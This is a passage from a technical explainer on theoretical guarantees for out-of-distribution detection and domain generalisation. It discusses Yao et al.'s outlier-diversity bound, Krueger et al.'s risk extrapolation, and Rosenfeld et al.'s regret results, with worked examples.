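Neither of these papers lets the learner train on outliers. Training outliers help because they rule out some of the possible worlds. For example, if they include photographs of lawnmowers, the data are no longer consistent with the world in which lawnmowers are cars. If later outliers come from the same source as the training outliers, detection becomes an ordinary two-class problem, and a finite VC dimension is again enough to make it learnable. But outliers from other sources can fall in regions that contain neither ordinary examples nor training outliers, and the two-worlds argument still applies there.

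Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, try to measure what remains unknown. They prove that, with high probability, a detector's error after deployment is at most the sum of:

- its error on the training examples
- a term that they expect to shrink towards zero as training approaches an ideal fit
- the *distribution shift error*
- terms for the complexity of the network class and the size of the sample
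- four times the lowest error that any network in the class could achieve after deployment.

The distribution shift error is the one that measures the gap between the training outliers and the later ones. Let $\mathcal{H}_{\text{aux}}$ be the set of detectors that do as well as possible on the ordinary data and training outliers, and let $h^*$ be a detector that does as well as possible on the inputs it will really meet. The term is

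$$\max_{h\in\mathcal{H}_{\text{aux}}}\;\Pr\big[h(x)\neq h^*(x)\big]$$

where $x$ is a random input after deployment. In other words, it is the largest share of later inputs that a detector could get wrong, compared with $h^*$, despite having learned everything the training data could teach it.

Suppose half of the later inputs are outliers, of which 60% are animals, 10% are mattresses and 30% are other things fallen off lorries. If the training outliers are all animals, a detector can fit them perfectly and still accept every fallen object, so the distribution shift error is 50% × 40%, or 20%. Ten million more photographs of animals wouldn't change this. Adding mattresses to the training outliers would reduce it to 15%.

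Yao and colleagues generalise this into a theorem that a more diverse set of outliers lowers the limit on the error, or at least doesn't raise it. The reasoning is short. A detector that is ideal on the larger set is also ideal on the smaller one, so the larger set leaves fewer candidates, and the worst of fewer candidates can't be worse. This depends on three assumptions that real training often breaks:

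- **Every training outlier is a real outlier.** Large web collections contain pictures of the known classes, as the 15 million Flickr photographs almost certainly did.
- **The more diverse set contains the whole of the smaller one.** The theorem doesn't apply if engineers replace ten classes of animal with a hundred kinds of furniture.
- **One network in the class can fit the ordinary data and all the outliers at once.** The proof relies on networks with no limit on their number of layers. A real network might get worse at flagging deer as it learns to flag mattresses.

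Even when all three hold, the theorem compares only upper limits on the errors, so an error can rise while its limit falls. The improvement can also be zero, for example if the added class is another species of deer that every candidate already flags. The theorem therefore doesn't predict how much variety will help or which classes to add, although experiments found that variety helped up to a point.

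Yao and colleagues extend the result to blends of two training outliers, assuming that a blend of two different classes belongs to neither. The extension also requires the blend to be an outlier, which isn't guaranteed. If ordinary inputs lie at 1 on a line and outliers lie at 0 and 2, an equal blend of the two outliers is an ordinary input.

In practice, the blending method improved on the energy-based training it builds on. With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data, it cut the share of outliers accepted from 19.3% to 8.5%. With ImageNet-200, the share fell from 58.1% to 48.6% for far outliers but only from 60.7% to 59.8% for near ones, so the blends seem to have supplied little of the information that separates similar classes.

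### Mixtures of training domains and extrapolation beyond them

Theories of OOD generalisation often start from several *domains*, such as labeled photographs from several cities or several kinds of weather. The simplest guarantee is for mixtures of these domains. If a model's error is 4% in clear weather and 10% in haze, its error on any mixture of the two lies between 4% and 10%, because it is a weighted average of those errors. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) point out in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* that preparing for the worst mixture is therefore the same as preparing for the worst single training domain. The guarantee doesn't extend to thick fog, which no mixture of clear and hazy photographs contains.

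Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, try to go further. They assume that later shifts will be of the same kind as the differences between training domains, but larger. To represent this, they let the weights in a mixture be negative, as long as they add up to 1. With a weight of 2 on haze and −1 on clear weather, the model above has an error of

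$$2\times10\%-1\times4\%=16\%$$

which continues the trend from clear weather to haze. A model with an error of 9% in both would stay at 9% however far the trend continued. Preparing for extrapolated domains therefore favours models with equal errors, even if this means doing worse in the easiest domain. The version that worked best in their experiments adds up the errors and a penalty on their variance. Ibrahim and colleagues used the same kind of penalty against several types of adversarial perturbation.

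The idea worked in a test where models had to tell low digits from high ones in coloured images. Shape gives the right label 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test. A model that uses colour therefore has training errors of 20% and 10%, while a model that uses shape has an error of 25% in both domains. Ordinary training produced a model that relied on colour and was 17.1% accurate on the test. With the variance penalty, accuracy was 68.7%, although Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that the settings had been tuned on the test data.

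The test suits the method perfectly, because the test domain is an exact extrapolation of the training domains, with weights of 8 and −7. For the model that uses colour, this gives

$$8\times20\%-7\times10\%=90\%$$

which is exactly its error when colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time. Real shifts needn't lie on such a line, and an extrapolation may not even describe a possible world. If 60% of clear photographs and 20% of hazy ones are sharp, weights of −1 and 2 give a domain in which −20% of photographs are sharp.

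Krueger and colleagues prove that equal errors across domains can force a model to learn the true causes of the label. For linear models, three domains per input variable are enough, each fixing that variable at a different value, provided that the inputs include all the direct causes of the label, the domains differ only through changes to the inputs, and the lowest possible error is the same for every input. Photographs don't meet these conditions. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 pixel values, so the theorem would require 451,584 domains, and the pixels don't cause the label. The condition on the lowest possible error can also fail. If one hospital's scanner is so poor that no model can get below 20% error there, a strong penalty on unequal errors pushes the error at the other hospitals up towards 20%.

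The penalised method's accuracy was within one percentage point of ordinary training's on four benchmarks where the settings were chosen without using the test data. Work by Rosenfeld and colleagues suggests why it is hard to do better in general. They study a game where, in each of many rounds, the learner chooses a model and an opponent chooses a weighted combination of known domains to test it on. The learner's *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight.

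If the opponent can use only mixtures, the worst-case regret after $T$ rounds grows at least as fast as $\log T$. Ordinary training on everything seen so far achieves this rate, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If negative weights are allowed, no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret shrinks to zero, because the opponent can choose each combination after seeing the learner's model.

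The average regret can shrink to zero against a weaker opponent that has to fix all its choices in advance. In the worst case, the total regret over $T$ rounds must still grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$. Ordinary training with added noise achieves this rate if it can solve a hard minimisation problem in each round. But making the average regret shrink to zero is NP-hard even against this opponent, so probably no efficient algorithm can do it.

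The difficulty comes from subtracting losses. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume that the loss in each domain is convex (bowl-shaped), which makes its lowest point easy to find. Mixtures of convex losses are also convex, but subtracting one convex loss from another can give almost any shape. For example, $2x^2-(x^4+\tfrac12x^2)$ has a dip at $x=0$ but eventually falls without limit on both sides.

These results describe the worst case, and another method can still beat ordinary training on a particular problem, as one does by a wide margin on the coloured digits. The guarantee for mixtures doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, because their losses aren't bowl-shaped. In every version of the game, the opponent can only reweight domains fixed at the start, so if those domains are clear weather and rain, it can't produce snow.
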